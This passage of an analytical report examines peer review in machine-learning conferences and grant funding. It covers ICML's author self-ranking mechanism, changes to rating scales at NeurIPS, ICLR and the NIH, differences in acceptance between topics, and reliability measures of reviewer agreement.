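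Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked highest received 27.36 citations on average and those they ranked lowest received 13.82. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12.41 and 6.36. The medians were much closer, at 8 and 6 for accepted papers and 3 and 2 for rejected ones, because a few papers received most of the citations.

Su and colleagues also conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. They grouped each author's papers by score instead of ranking and compared the highest-scored paper with the lowest-scored one.

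| | Accepted: top | Accepted: bottom | Rejected: top | Rejected: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' rankings | 27.36 | 13.82 | 12.41 | 6.36 |
| Scores after the rebuttal | 25.58 | 17.64 | 9.99 | 9.15 |
| Scores before the rebuttal | 23.62 | 18.18 | 9.98 | 8.70 |

For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a lower score than the authors' other submissions. The averages cover 280 authors, so this paper adds at least 3.5 citations to the top group's average under the rankings and to the bottom group's average under the scores. Without it, the gap under the rankings would shrink from 13.5 to about 10, while the gap under the final scores would grow from 7.9 to about 11. The upper quartiles are already the same under both methods, at 21 and 15 citations.

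The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, where the rankings separate the groups and the scores barely do. But this comparison puts scores at a disadvantage, because ICML had already used them to decide which papers to reject, so the rejected papers differed little in score. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence, since they count each author as a separate observation even when co-authors ranked the same papers.

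Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 came first in at least one author's ranking, while 14 had the highest initial score among an author's submissions. This is a small difference for so few papers.

Authors may also have influenced the citations or known about them in advance. Su and colleagues find similar results after excluding self-citations, and the top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers appeared as preprints only four days apart on average. Top-ranked papers also received more than twice as many stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Authors may still have promoted their favourite papers more. More than a quarter of the papers were public before the submission deadline, so some authors could see readers' reactions before ranking their work. Others knew what earlier reviewers had thought, since low-ranked papers were more likely to be resubmissions that another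 conference had rejected.

### Gaming and the advantage of long lists

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the 2023 study with comments from other researchers. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, argue that the honesty theorem covers a single conference, but real conferences are held every year, so authors can try different ranking strategies and learn which ones benefit them. Other commentators warned that senior researchers might favour papers by students who are looking for jobs.

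*Rejoinder* accepts these concerns as valid and recommends starting with low-stakes uses. The 2023 data cannot resolve them because the rankings had no consequences. In the survey, 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it had consequences.

The second objection is that the mechanism favours prolific authors, because longer rankings improve scores more. *Rejoinder* replies that a more accurate score is not necessarily a higher one. It also tests a variant that splits each long list into blocks of papers on similar topics and applies the mechanism within each block.

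| Proxy squared error | Raw scores | Original mechanism | Topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with 2 ranked papers | 2.55 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Authors with 17 ranked papers | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The blocks narrow the gap in improvement between the two groups from 39 percentage points to 20, although only two authors ranked 17 papers. Overall, the variant still reduces the proxy error by about 21%.

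Authors with a single submission have nothing to rank. Most of them write with someone who has several, so 77% of the 2023 submissions had at least one author who could have ranked them. *Rejoinder* uses this figure to answer concerns about coverage, but participation was voluntary and the rankings covered only 40%. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* adds that an author who works in two fields provides a rare comparison between them, but such comparisons cannot correct a difference in standards between whole fields.

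### Would reviewers' rankings work better?

Wang and Shi propose using reviewers' rankings of papers instead, which would treat all authors alike. They simulated a conference the size of ICML 2023 in which reviewers differ in leniency. Each simulated reviewer gives noisy scores, ranks the same papers according to the Plackett–Luce model, and then adjusts the scores to fit the ranking.

To combine these rankings, Wang and Shi put all papers that never lose a comparison in a top tier, remove them, and repeat with the rest. About 1,000 of the 6,538 papers never lost, so rankings alone could not order them. Within each tier, the method orders papers by average score. It then applies isotonic regression to the complete order and averages the result with the original scores. The table shows the root mean squared error of each method.

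| | Base case | No differences in leniency | No noise in scores | More leniency | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.850 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 1.077 | 0.948 |
| With reviewers' rankings | 0.752 | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.888 | 0.836 |
| With authors' rankings | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.650 | 0.984 | 0.872 |
| With both | 0.709 | 0.585 | 0.571 | 0.829 | 0.782 |

Reviewers' rankings work better than authors' rankings in four of the five cases, even though the simulated authors always know the correct order and the reviewers make mistakes. In the other case, where reviewers don't differ in leniency, using their rankings makes the scores worse.

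Real conferences may be closer to that exception. In the simulation, leniency alone produces a squared error of 0.48 in the average scores (0.693 squared), compared with 0.35 for noise alone. At NeurIPS 2014, the variance of leniency was only about a fifth of the variance of private opinion. The model also draws each reviewer's ranking independently of the initial scores, in effect giving the reviewer a second look at every paper. A real reviewer who misunderstood a paper would probably repeat the mistake when ranking it. Wang and Shi present the method as an illustration without theoretical support.

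### The 2026 policy

ICML repeated the survey in 2024 and 2025, collecting rankings of 2,184 and 3,171 submissions. In 2026 it began using the rankings. Su and Su, the conference's integrity chair and associate integrity chair, describe the procedure in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

Authors with several submissions may rank them just after the deadline. Once the initial scores are in, the organisers run the mechanism separately for each author who sent a ranking and average each paper's adjusted scores. They then sort the papers into a few categories by the absolute difference between this average and the original score. Area chairs and the senior area chairs who oversee them see only the category. In response, they can recruit an emergency reviewer or re-examine the reviews themselves.

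Hiding the direction of the discrepancy keeps area chairs from simply adopting the authors' preferences, but they can sometimes guess the direction because the mechanism never raises the score of an author's highest-scoring paper. For example, if a paper that scored 9 has a large discrepancy, its authors almost certainly ranked it below one that scored lower.

The discrepancy often identifies papers whose reviews surprised their authors. In a second survey in 2023, Su and colleagues asked authors which of their papers had received the most unexpected reviews. Authors named the paper with the largest discrepancy in 79% of cases, and the paper whose reviewers disagreed most in 50%. The result is partly circular, because the discrepancy is calculated using the author's own ranking. The result also doesn't show that the surprising reviews were poor.

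Su and Su chose to average over authors because that version had the lowest error in 2023, although Su and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper on the 2023 experiment that it does not generally guarantee honest rankings. Averaging also breaks the announcement's guarantee that a paper all its authors rank first will have an adjusted score at least as high as those of their other submissions. Suppose an author's papers P and Q score 5 and 4, and the author ranks P first. Q has a second author, who ranks it above another paper that scored 9. The adjustment based on the second author's ranking raises Q to 6.5, so Q's average across its two authors is 5.25, higher than P's 5.

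The incentives also differ from those in the theorem, which assumes that authors want high adjusted scores. Under the 2026 policy, an author can use a ranking to get further review. Suppose an author expects scores of 5.5 and 3.5 at a conference that accepts papers from about 6. An honest ranking would leave the scores unchanged, and the conference would probably reject both papers. A reversed ranking would move both scores by a full point and might bring in another reviewer for each paper. An author who expects an 8 and a 7 has more to lose from further review and can avoid it by declaring a tie, which always produces a discrepancy of zero.

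Su and colleagues recommended testing for such behaviour with a randomized experiment in which only some authors' rankings count. According to *Rejoinder*, a randomized experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026 in May, with findings due later in the year. The organisers had apparently published none by early October. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports a separate randomized experiment at the conference on rules for reviewers' use of language models.

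## Records of how rating scales are used

Author rankings are used to adjust reviewers' scores without changing the rating scale. Conferences and funders have more often changed the scale itself by relabelling its steps, reducing their number or spacing them differently. Large sets of real scores show how reviewers responded.

### Percentile labels at NeurIPS 2016

NeurIPS reviewers in 2016 scored submissions on four criteria, using a 1–5 scale that defined the top three scores by percentile. A 5 meant the top 0.1% of submissions, a 4 meant the top 3%, and a 3 meant the top 30%, or "poster level". A 2 meant "sub-standard for NIPS" and a 1 meant "low or very low". Shah and colleagues analysed the 13,674 reviews.

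| Score | Share implied by the labels | Technical quality | Novelty | Impact | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 45.9% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 70% (with 1) | 38.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 28.1% |
| 1 | | 6.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% |

Nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher, about twice the intended share. Between 10% and 16% were 4 or 5, depending on the criterion, compared with an intended 3%.

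Shah and colleagues suggest that the submissions may have been unusually good or the reviewers poorly calibrated. Good submissions cannot explain the excess if reviewers took the percentages literally, because only 30% of papers can be in the top 30%. They could explain it if reviewers went by the words "poster level" instead, since 60% of papers might well deserve a poster. The label combined an absolute standard with a relative one, and reviewers could not always satisfy both.

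Reviewers also had little basis for judging percentiles, since someone who reads five randomly chosen papers has an 86% chance of seeing none from the top 3%.

A forced distribution, which requires each reviewer to give a fixed share of each score, would have produced the intended totals. But with so few papers per reviewer, it would also have introduced errors. Suppose every reviewer with five papers had to give a 3 or higher to one or two of them. In a third of random batches, either none of the five papers or more than two of them belong to the top 30%, so the rule would force a wrong score. A forced distribution would be much safer for a judge with 100 papers, who would have between 21 and 39 from the top 30% about 95% of the time.

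Shah and colleagues recommend removing the numbers from such scales or using rankings instead. They also suggest telling authors where their paper's scores fall among all submissions. The conference accepted only 23% of papers in 2016, so many authors were frustrated to see good scores followed by a rejection.

### How bunching hides differences

Suppose that reviewers' impressions of two excellent papers, X and Y, average 7 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the scale stops at 6. Each reviewer reports the nearest available whole number. The expected scores are then 5.93 for X and 6.00 for Y, so the 2-point gap shrinks to 0.07. With four reviewers per paper, both papers receive only sixes 76% of the time.

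This is a ceiling effect. Adding reviewers could overcome it, but the gap between the average scores would reach twice its standard error only with about 60 reviewers per paper. A reviewer who read both papers and compared the two impressions, however, would prefer Y 92% of the time.

A scale's labels can also compress scores. If the 2016 reviewers had followed their labels exactly, nine out of ten papers in the top 30% on a criterion would have received a 3, and two papers from that group would have tied on it 82% of the time. Reviewers gave more 4s than the labels called for, which made it easier to tell the best papers apart. But they also gave too many 3s, which made it harder to tell papers apart near the acceptance line. On technical quality, for example, the 3s covered the scores from about the top 10% to the top 55%, and the conference had to draw its line within that range.

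Shah and colleagues examined 26,106 cases where one reviewer had scored two papers and found that, on each criterion, the reviewer gave both papers the same score more than 30% of the time. Two scores drawn at random from a column of the table above would match 34% to 37% of the time, so the bunching of scores alone is enough to explain the ties. Ties were about a tenth more common among the papers that mattered most for decisions, which were the accepted papers and an equal number of the best-scoring rejected ones.

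### What the reviewers' rankings added

The rankings that 2,189 of these reviewers supplied after reviewing had no ties. To check whether the rankings were reliable, Shah and colleagues looked at pairs of papers that two reviewers had both read. The reviewers disagreed about the order roughly as often in their rankings as in their scores. Although about a third of reviewers did not send a ranking, the rankings provided 696 such comparisons, while the scores provided only 513 to 572, depending on the criterion, because tied scores did not count.

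Many of the extra comparisons must involve papers that a reviewer had scored equally. If reviewers had broken these ties at random, disagreement should have risen. So the tie-breaks probably contain some information, although the samples are too small to show how much.

When the conference accepted only one of two papers a reviewer had assessed, the reviewer had ranked that paper higher about five times out of six. Among the stronger papers, the reviewer's ranking contradicted the decision 27% to 28% of the time. These figures may make the rankings look better than they were, because reviewers submitted them after the discussions, when they may have known the likely decisions.

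The rankings also exposed contradictions within reviews. In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer reported a "fatal flaw" in a paper and still ranked it above one without such a flaw. Either these reviewers were careless or the form left out something they cared about. Shah and colleagues recommend asking reviewers for both scores on individual criteria and one overall ranking.

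Rankings cannot help where reviewers have no shared opinion. Shah and colleagues looked for the largest group of papers within which reviewers' scores agreed on the order at most 51% of the time. In 2016 this group was the top 30% of papers. In 2015, when reviewers gave a single score from 1 to 10, it was a group in the middle with 45% of papers.

The smaller group in 2016 may reflect the new form, since an average of four scores can separate papers that tie on any one of them. But the organisers had also nearly doubled the number of reviewers and changed how they recruited them. The method also understates reviewers' agreement on top papers because it selects those papers by average score. A paper that one reviewer disliked can enter the group only if others liked it, which makes reviewers look more opposed than they are.

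### Fewer steps and new labels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, tried to reduce compression by changing its scale in 2009. Reviewers had previously scored grant applications from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, which allowed 41 scores. The new scale uses whole numbers from 1 (best) to 9. Scores again bunched near the good end.

The NIH also converts many panels' average scores into percentiles by comparing each application with others that the same panel reviewed recently. This corrects for generous panels without asking reviewers to estimate percentiles, but the conversion cannot separate two applications with the same average.

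Reducing the number of steps discards some information, but usually not much. Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds about

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

to the variance of a score, as long as the step is not much wider than the noise. That is 0.08 for steps of 1 and 0.33 for steps of 2. At NeurIPS 2014, where the steps were 1 point wide, private opinion had a variance of 1.27. Steps of 2 would have raised this to about 1.52, which is equivalent to losing one reviewer in six. Infinitely fine steps would have reduced it by only 7%. Disagreement between reviewers limits the precision of a score far more than the number of steps does.

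A coarser scale may also reduce bias towards prestigious authors. This bias appeared to fall when ICLR went from ten steps to four in 2020, presumably to make reviewing easier, according to *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). Before the change, a ten-percentile drop in an author's prestige was associated with a drop of about 3% in the acceptance rate. The association was weaker afterwards (p = 0.029). An earlier randomized experiment had found that a coarser scale reduced gender bias in evaluations, which makes the result more plausible. Still, the ICLR evidence comes from a single change between two years, and anything else that changed in 2020 could have contributed. The study does not compare average scores across the two years because the numbers had different meanings.

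In 2025, NeurIPS replaced its ten-point scale with a six-point scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with "borderline reject" and "borderline accept" in the middle. Joanne, a user of the CSPaper forum, said the change was meant to simplify evaluation, reduce ambiguity and make reviews more consistent.

ICML's reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 in 2023, but by 2026 its scale also had six steps. Its labels are longer and describe the kind of paper that deserves each score. A 5, for example, requires a technically solid paper with high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate to high impact on several. In its reviewer instructions, ICML adds "Please use sparingly" to the two middle steps, "weak reject" and "weak accept". *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs' announcement of that year's changes (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), does not explain the scale.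 Neither conference appears to have published scores from before and after its change that would show whether the new steps helped.

Discouraging the middle of the scale will probably spread the scores without necessarily making them more informative. Suppose three reviewers are undecided about a paper and choose a side at random. If they answer 3 or 4, their average has a standard deviation of 0.29. If they avoid the middle and answer 2 or 5, it has a standard deviation of 0.87. The scores are three times as spread out but contain no more information. Avoiding the middle also gives a reviewer who barely leans towards acceptance the same weight as one who is convinced.

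### ICLR before and after its 2026 scale

ICLR publishes the scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the effects of a new scale are easier to see there. In 2024 and 2025 its reviewers could give a 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, 2025). A 5 meant "marginally below the acceptance threshold" and a 6 "marginally above" (*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026). In 2026 the options became 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the two scores on either side of the threshold were 2 points apart instead of 1. ICLR's reviewer guide for that year does not explain the change.

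| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the rebuttal | 4.86 | 4.78 | 4.21 |
| Average final score | 5.11 | 5.12 | 4.21 |
| Standard deviation of papers' final averages | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

The final scores in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* give the misleading impression that reviewers became much harsher and that they used less of the scale.

Scores at ICLR usually rise during the rebuttal. In 2025 reviewers raised 23% of their scores and lowered 1%. The 2026 figures lack this rise because ICLR reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal (ICLR, 2026). Someone had exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors and reviewers, and there were reports of threats and collusion. The fair comparison is therefore between the initial averages, which fell by 0.57, from 4.78 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026.

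The new scale could account for the whole fall in the average score. A reviewer who would have given a 1, 3 or 5 on the old scale now had to give a 0, 2 or 4, which is one point lower. If nobody's opinion changed, the average would fall by one point multiplied by the share of reviews at those three levels. A 57% share would be enough to explain the fall, and that share is plausible for a conference whose average initial score was below the threshold.

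The spread needs a similar correction. Kargaran and colleagues report that about half of the papers in 2025 gained points during the rebuttal, and their average rose from 5.21 to 5.97. Papers whose scores did not change averaged 4.30, so the rebuttal widened the gap between the stronger half and the rest. If the spread within these groups stayed the same, the standard deviation before the rebuttal was only about 1.04, and the 2026 figure of 1.15 would be about 11% higher.

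Even this increase does not show that the scale distinguishes papers better. Moving the two middle steps apart would spread the averages even if no opinions changed, and it also widens the gaps between reviewers of the same paper. *DeepInstructor* (2026), which describes an AI system for evaluating research ideas, reports the score gaps for 112,001 pairs of reviewers on the new scale. The two scores were equal in 34% of pairs, one step apart in 46%, and at least two steps apart in 20%, so the average gap was at least 1.7 points. By Kargaran and colleagues' figures, the corresponding gap in 2025 was about 1.5 points before the rebuttal, both for rejected papers and for those accepted as posters. Disagreement between reviewers therefore grew proportionally at least as much as the estimated spread between papers.

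The new spacing also increased the effect of one reviewer's borderline choice. Changing a 5 to a 6 on the old scale raised the average of four reviews by 0.25, while changing a 4 to a 6 on the new scale raises it by 0.5. If averages followed a normal distribution, the first change would move a paper near the acceptance line past about 7% of submissions, and the second would move it past about 14%.

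These shifts matter more when area chairs follow the averages closely. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, measured how closely they did so at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The researchers grouped papers with similar average scores and calculated the entropy of the decisions in each group,

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of papers with outcome $s$ (rejection, poster, spotlight or oral presentation). The entropy is zero if all papers in a group have the same outcome and highest if the four outcomes are equally common.

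Entropy generally rose as the conference grew, while the distribution of scores stayed stable. In 2025 it fell well below the trend, even though submissions reached a record 11,672. Yang and colleagues infer that area chairs relied more on average scores because of their workload. The data show that decisions matched average scores more closely, but not why. For example, replies from submitting authors may have changed more scores that year, so that the final averages already reflected arguments that area chairs would otherwise have had to weigh.

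### The same score in different topics

Reviewers in different fields can also use the same scale differently. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They used a clustering program to group the papers by topic, based on titles and abstracts, and compared acceptance rates between topics for papers with nearly the same average score. The table gives the overall acceptance rate near each score and the average rates for the five highest and five lowest topics. It includes only topics with at least 50 papers near that score.

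| Average score | All papers | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Among papers scoring near 5, those in the top five topics were eight times as likely to be accepted as those in the bottom five. Xu and colleagues stress that this is the largest ratio they observed rather than a typical one. Picking the extremes among 55 topics exaggerates the difference, since some topics will have had unusually high or low acceptance rates by chance.

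The table also combines six years of scores, although the scale changed during that time. An average of 5 was a much better result in 2026, when accepted papers averaged 5.39, than in 2025, when they averaged 6.43. Topics that have grown recently will therefore appear to have an advantage. Suppose that ICLR accepted 10% of papers with a 5 before 2026 and 60% in 2026, regardless of topic. A topic with 90% of its papers in 2026 would have a combined acceptance rate of 55%, and a topic with 10% in 2026 would have a rate of 15%. Real topics differ this much in their growth. Xu and colleagues counted 34 papers on test-time scaling in 2025 and 323 in 2026, while papers on generative adversarial networks, an older technique, went from 76 to 78.

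Their figures for 2026 alone do not have this problem. Near a score of 5, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points, across 47 topics. The topic at the 90th percentile had an acceptance rate 15.29 points higher than the one at the 10th.

Chance could produce much of this typical gap. If every topic had a true acceptance rate of 50% and 60 papers near that score, random variation would create a median difference of about 6 percentage points. With 200 papers per topic, the difference would still exceed 3 points.

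A test that uses all the topics together provides better evidence for a real but modest effect. Xu and colleagues predicted the decisions on 48,800 papers from the papers' scores, with a separate curve for each year, and then added 146 topics to the model. This improved the fit by 180.4, about a quarter more than the 146 that irrelevant topics would give on average (p = 0.028).

Xu and colleagues report that in 2026 ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers in ten fast-growing topics and 24.6% in ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. The two groups' median scores were almost the same, at 4.29 and 4.22. Xu and colleagues chose the groups after the fact and treat the result as descriptive.

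Papers with equal scores need not be equally good, so none of this proves that ICLR treated topics unequally. Suppose reviewers in one field score equally good papers one point lower than reviewers in another. A fair area chair would accept a 5 in the harsh field and require a 6 in the lenient one, so a score of 5 would have different acceptance odds in the two fields. Equal odds would put authors in the harsh field at a disadvantage.

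Area chairs also know things that the average score leaves out, such as the content of the reviews and the authors' replies. This was especially important in 2026, when ICLR reset the scores, assigned new area chairs and asked them to infer what would have happened if the discussion had continued. Two papers with an average of 5 could therefore deserve different decisions if only one set of authors had answered the reviewers' objections. If convincing replies were more common in some topics, those topics would have had higher acceptance rates at the same recorded score.

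Xu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the differences. Topics with a higher acceptance threshold did not have more confident reviewers, and acceptance rates did not fall more in fast-growing areas. Adding reviewers' confidence, their disagreement and the length of their reviews to the model did not weaken the effect of topic. But none of these variables measures the quality of the papers or how convincing the authors' replies were.

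## Reliability studies of structured review forms

A structured form asks reviewers separately about matters such as soundness, novelty and clarity. This limits their freedom to decide what to judge, whereas a new scale changes only how they report a judgment. If reviewers disagree partly because they look at different things, a structured form should bring their verdicts closer together. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, and little of it suggests a large effect.

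### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers score five papers from 1 to 10 and recommend accepting every paper to which they give at least a 6.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| The other reviewer | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between papers:

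$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance in quality between papers, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between reviewers' scores for the same paper. Half the squared difference between a paper's two scores is an estimate of $\sigma^2$. The five papers give 2, 8, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2.4. The papers' average scores have a variance of 2.5, of which 2.4/2 = 1.2 is noise, so $\tau^2$ is 1.3. The ICC is therefore 1.3/(1.3 + 2.4), or 0.35.

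That is the reliability of one reviewer's score. The average of $n$ reviewers has a reliability of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

which comes to 0.62 for three reviewers.

Kappa measures agreement on categories, such as acceptance and rejection, and corrects for agreement by chance. The two reviewers agree on three of the five papers, or 60%. Each accepts 40% of the papers, so by chance they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48 points that they achieve:

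$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.17.$$

Statisticians disagree about how to correct for chance agreement. The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed on 74% of papers. Cohen's kappa, the version used above, is 0.33 for these data, based on an expected chance agreement of 61%, while the statistician Gwet's coefficient is 0.58, based on 39%. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, favors such alternatives to Cohen's kappa and questions the common view that journal reviewing is unreliable.

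### The usual level of agreement

The example's coefficients are close to the averages for real journals. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 70 coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), and the mean kappa was 0.17. They describe this kappa as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict. This overstates the agreement, since the same kappa in the example means agreement only 8 percentage points above chance.

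Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found lower reliability. The predicted value falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication bias, since small studies may get published only if they find high agreement. Giving large studies more weight in the analysis produces a mean of 0.23.

The meta-analysis provides a baseline for reviewer agreement but does not test structured forms, because it did not compare forms with separate criteria to forms without them. It examined several other features of reviewing and found that neither the discipline nor hiding authors' names from reviewers had a detectable effect on agreement.

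### Criteria in grant review

Funders use fixed criteria more often than journals do, yet their reviewers do not seem to agree with each other more than journal reviewers do. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists seven earlier studies of grant review, in which single-reviewer reliability ranges from 0 to 0.41. The comparison with journals is rough, partly because some of these studies left out the weakest applications.

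A better test compares criteria within one form. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 applications for R01 grants, the NIH's main project grants. The NIH had funded half of the applications as submitted. The others were rejected first versions of projects that it funded later. Each scientist read three applications, so each application had about 26 reviewers. The reviewers scored each application's overall impact and five criteria: significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment.

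For overall impact, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Most of the separate criteria did no better, and all except investigator needed at least ten reviewers to reach 0.5. Significance needed 21, or 17 if only the order of the applications matters, because differences in reviewers' leniency then don't count as error. By these figures, leniency accounts for about a fifth of the disagreement on significance, so even a perfect correction for it would leave most of the disagreement.

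The investigator criterion had a three-reviewer reliability of 0.29, or 0.35 when only the order of the applications was considered. Forscher and colleagues suggest that this criterion may be easier to judge because reviewers can count an applicant's grants and publications.

The reviewers' free text was even less consistent than their scores. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, such as praise and references to ability, and estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Word counts are a crude measure because two reviewers can make the same criticism in different words.

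Other data also suggest that narrower questions do not produce more agreement. Erosheva and colleagues cite a 2003 study of Australian grant applications by Jayasinghe and colleagues, in which scores for criteria such as originality and methodology were no more reliable than overall scores. But in both studies the reviewers who gave the overall scores had also scored the criteria, so neither study can rule out that the overall scores would have been less reliable without the form.

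Changing who reads the applications can have a larger effect. Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian trial in which a few expert readers each reviewed every proposal in their subfield. With 4.3 readers per proposal, ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. These ratings were again of people's records, though, and the readers were chosen for their greater expertise in addition to being asked to read every proposal.

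Most other features of reviewers and reviews explain little about how much reviewers agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Their model included reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, the research area, and the depth of the review. Several of these had statistically significant associations with agreement, but most effects were small.

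### When reliability looks like zero

The most pessimistic result comes from a replication of NIH review, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 applications whose projects the NIH had funded, some only after revision. The estimated reliability of their 83 ratings was zero, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. Pier and colleagues conclude that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

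Some of this disagreement was about how to use the scale. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news report on the study, quotes a researcher who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in turning the number of weaknesses into a score, while different reviewers did it differently. A criterion cannot fix this by itself, because two reviewers may find the same three weaknesses and still give a 2 and a 5.

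Discussion did not solve the problem either, because different panels settled on different scores. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents results from related work with several mock panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

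Erosheva and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that peer review is arbitrary. The ICC compares differences between applications with differences between reviewers, so it falls when all the applications are good. In the example with five papers, keeping only the best three leaves averages of 7, 6 and 5, whose variance is 1. The estimated noise in those averages is 2, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ is negative and the usual method sets it to zero, even though the three papers' scores are the same as before.

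Erosheva and colleagues demonstrate the effect on two sets of applications that span the full range of quality, with scores given before any discussion.

| | American Institute of Biological Sciences | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 72 | 2,076 |
| Scale | 1 to 5, in steps of 0.1 | 1 to 9, in whole numbers |
| Reliability of one reviewer | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Reliability of three reviewers | 0.64 | 0.61 |

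When they kept only the top 69% or less of either set, the estimated reliability fell to zero.

The top applications were chosen by the same scores whose reliability was then measured, which exaggerates the fall in reliability. Suppose quality and noise follow normal distributions and a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34 across all applications. If a researcher keeps the top half by the average score of three reviewers, the single-reviewer reliability estimated from those same scores falls to about zero. If the researcher instead selects by the average score of three other reviewers, the estimate falls only to 0.24.

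Pier and colleagues studied funded projects, which earlier NIH panels had selected. Erosheva and colleagues place these applications in roughly the top 18%. Under the same assumptions, the expected reliability is about 0.21 if the earlier panels were as reliable as three independent reviewers, and about 0.10 if they sorted the applications perfectly. The narrow range of quality therefore explains much of the low agreement, but the expected reliability would fall within Pier and colleagues' confidence interval only if the original selection had been very accurate.

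A reliability of 0.61 is good by a common rule of thumb, but it still allows many mistakes in selection. If a funder supports the fifth of applications with the highest average scores from three such reviewers, the same normal model predicts that about 63% of the funded applications belong to the true top fifth. With one reviewer, the figure is 49%.

A narrow range of scores can also make agreement look high. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain this. Uniformly good proposals bring reviewers' scores closer together but lower an ICC, so the same scores can look consistent or arbitrary depending on the measure of agreement.

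### Elsevier's structured questions

In August 2022, Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals that had not used structured questions before. Eight of the questions had open text fields, and the ninth was a yes-or-no question about language editing. Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, studied 107 manuscripts, each with two reviews, from 23 of these journals.

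The two reviewers made the same recommendation for 41% of the manuscripts, compared with 31% in the same journals from 2019 to 2021 (p = 0.0275). This is the most direct evidence that structured questions increase agreement, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. The pilot sample contained at most five manuscripts per journal, and they were among the first to receive two reviews within two months. Manuscripts that get prompt reviews may be easier to judge, and Malički and Mehmani could not select the earlier manuscripts in the same way.

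The way reviewers used the form also makes a large effect less likely. About half of them pasted a complete traditional report into the comments field. They had probably written it before they saw the questions, so the questions came too late to guide their reading.

There is better evidence that the questions made reviews more complete. The traditional reports covered a median of four of the nine topics, and only 16% asked the authors to state specific limitations, whereas 92% of reviewers answered every question.

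Reviewers agreed to different degrees on different questions:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Do the structure, flow or writing need improving? | 72% |
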